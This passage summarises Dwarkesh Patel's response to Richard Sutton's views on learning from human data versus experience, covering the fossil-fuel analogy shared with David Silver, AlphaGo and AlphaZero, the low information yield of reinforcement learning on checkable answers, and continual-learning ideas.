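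In a longer reply written after the interview, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel compares human data to fossil fuel, an analogy borrowed from Sutskever. Patel argues that coal and oil will run out, but that nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. Silver uses the same analogy to argue the opposite. In remarks to WIRED that appear in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, Silver calls human data a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves the renewable source. They disagree mainly about whether it is time to switch to such systems.

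AlphaGo partly supports Patel's position. It learned from human games first and still became superhuman, so starting with human data did not limit it to human level. AlphaZero was stronger without that data, but it had the exact rules of Go and could play millions of games. Nobody has trained a network from random weights to write working applications or win an olympiad medal, and Patel thinks nobody could, because such a network would almost never earn a reward.

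Patel accepts several of Sutton's criticisms. Companies use most of a language model's computing to run it for users, and the model learns nothing from that use. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also provides information slowly. If a model succeeds a quarter of the time, a pass or fail result carries 0.81 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss, and the attempt behind it may be tens of thousands of tokens long. An animal, by contrast, learns from what it sees along the way as well as from the outcome.

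Patel has heard from researchers that the obvious remedy, continuing to train the model on everything it observes, works badly in its simplest form. Patel suggests giving the model a fine-tuning tool so that it can choose what to train on, and using reinforcement learning to reward it when that training helps it solve a problem too big for its context, but doesn't claim to know whether this would work.
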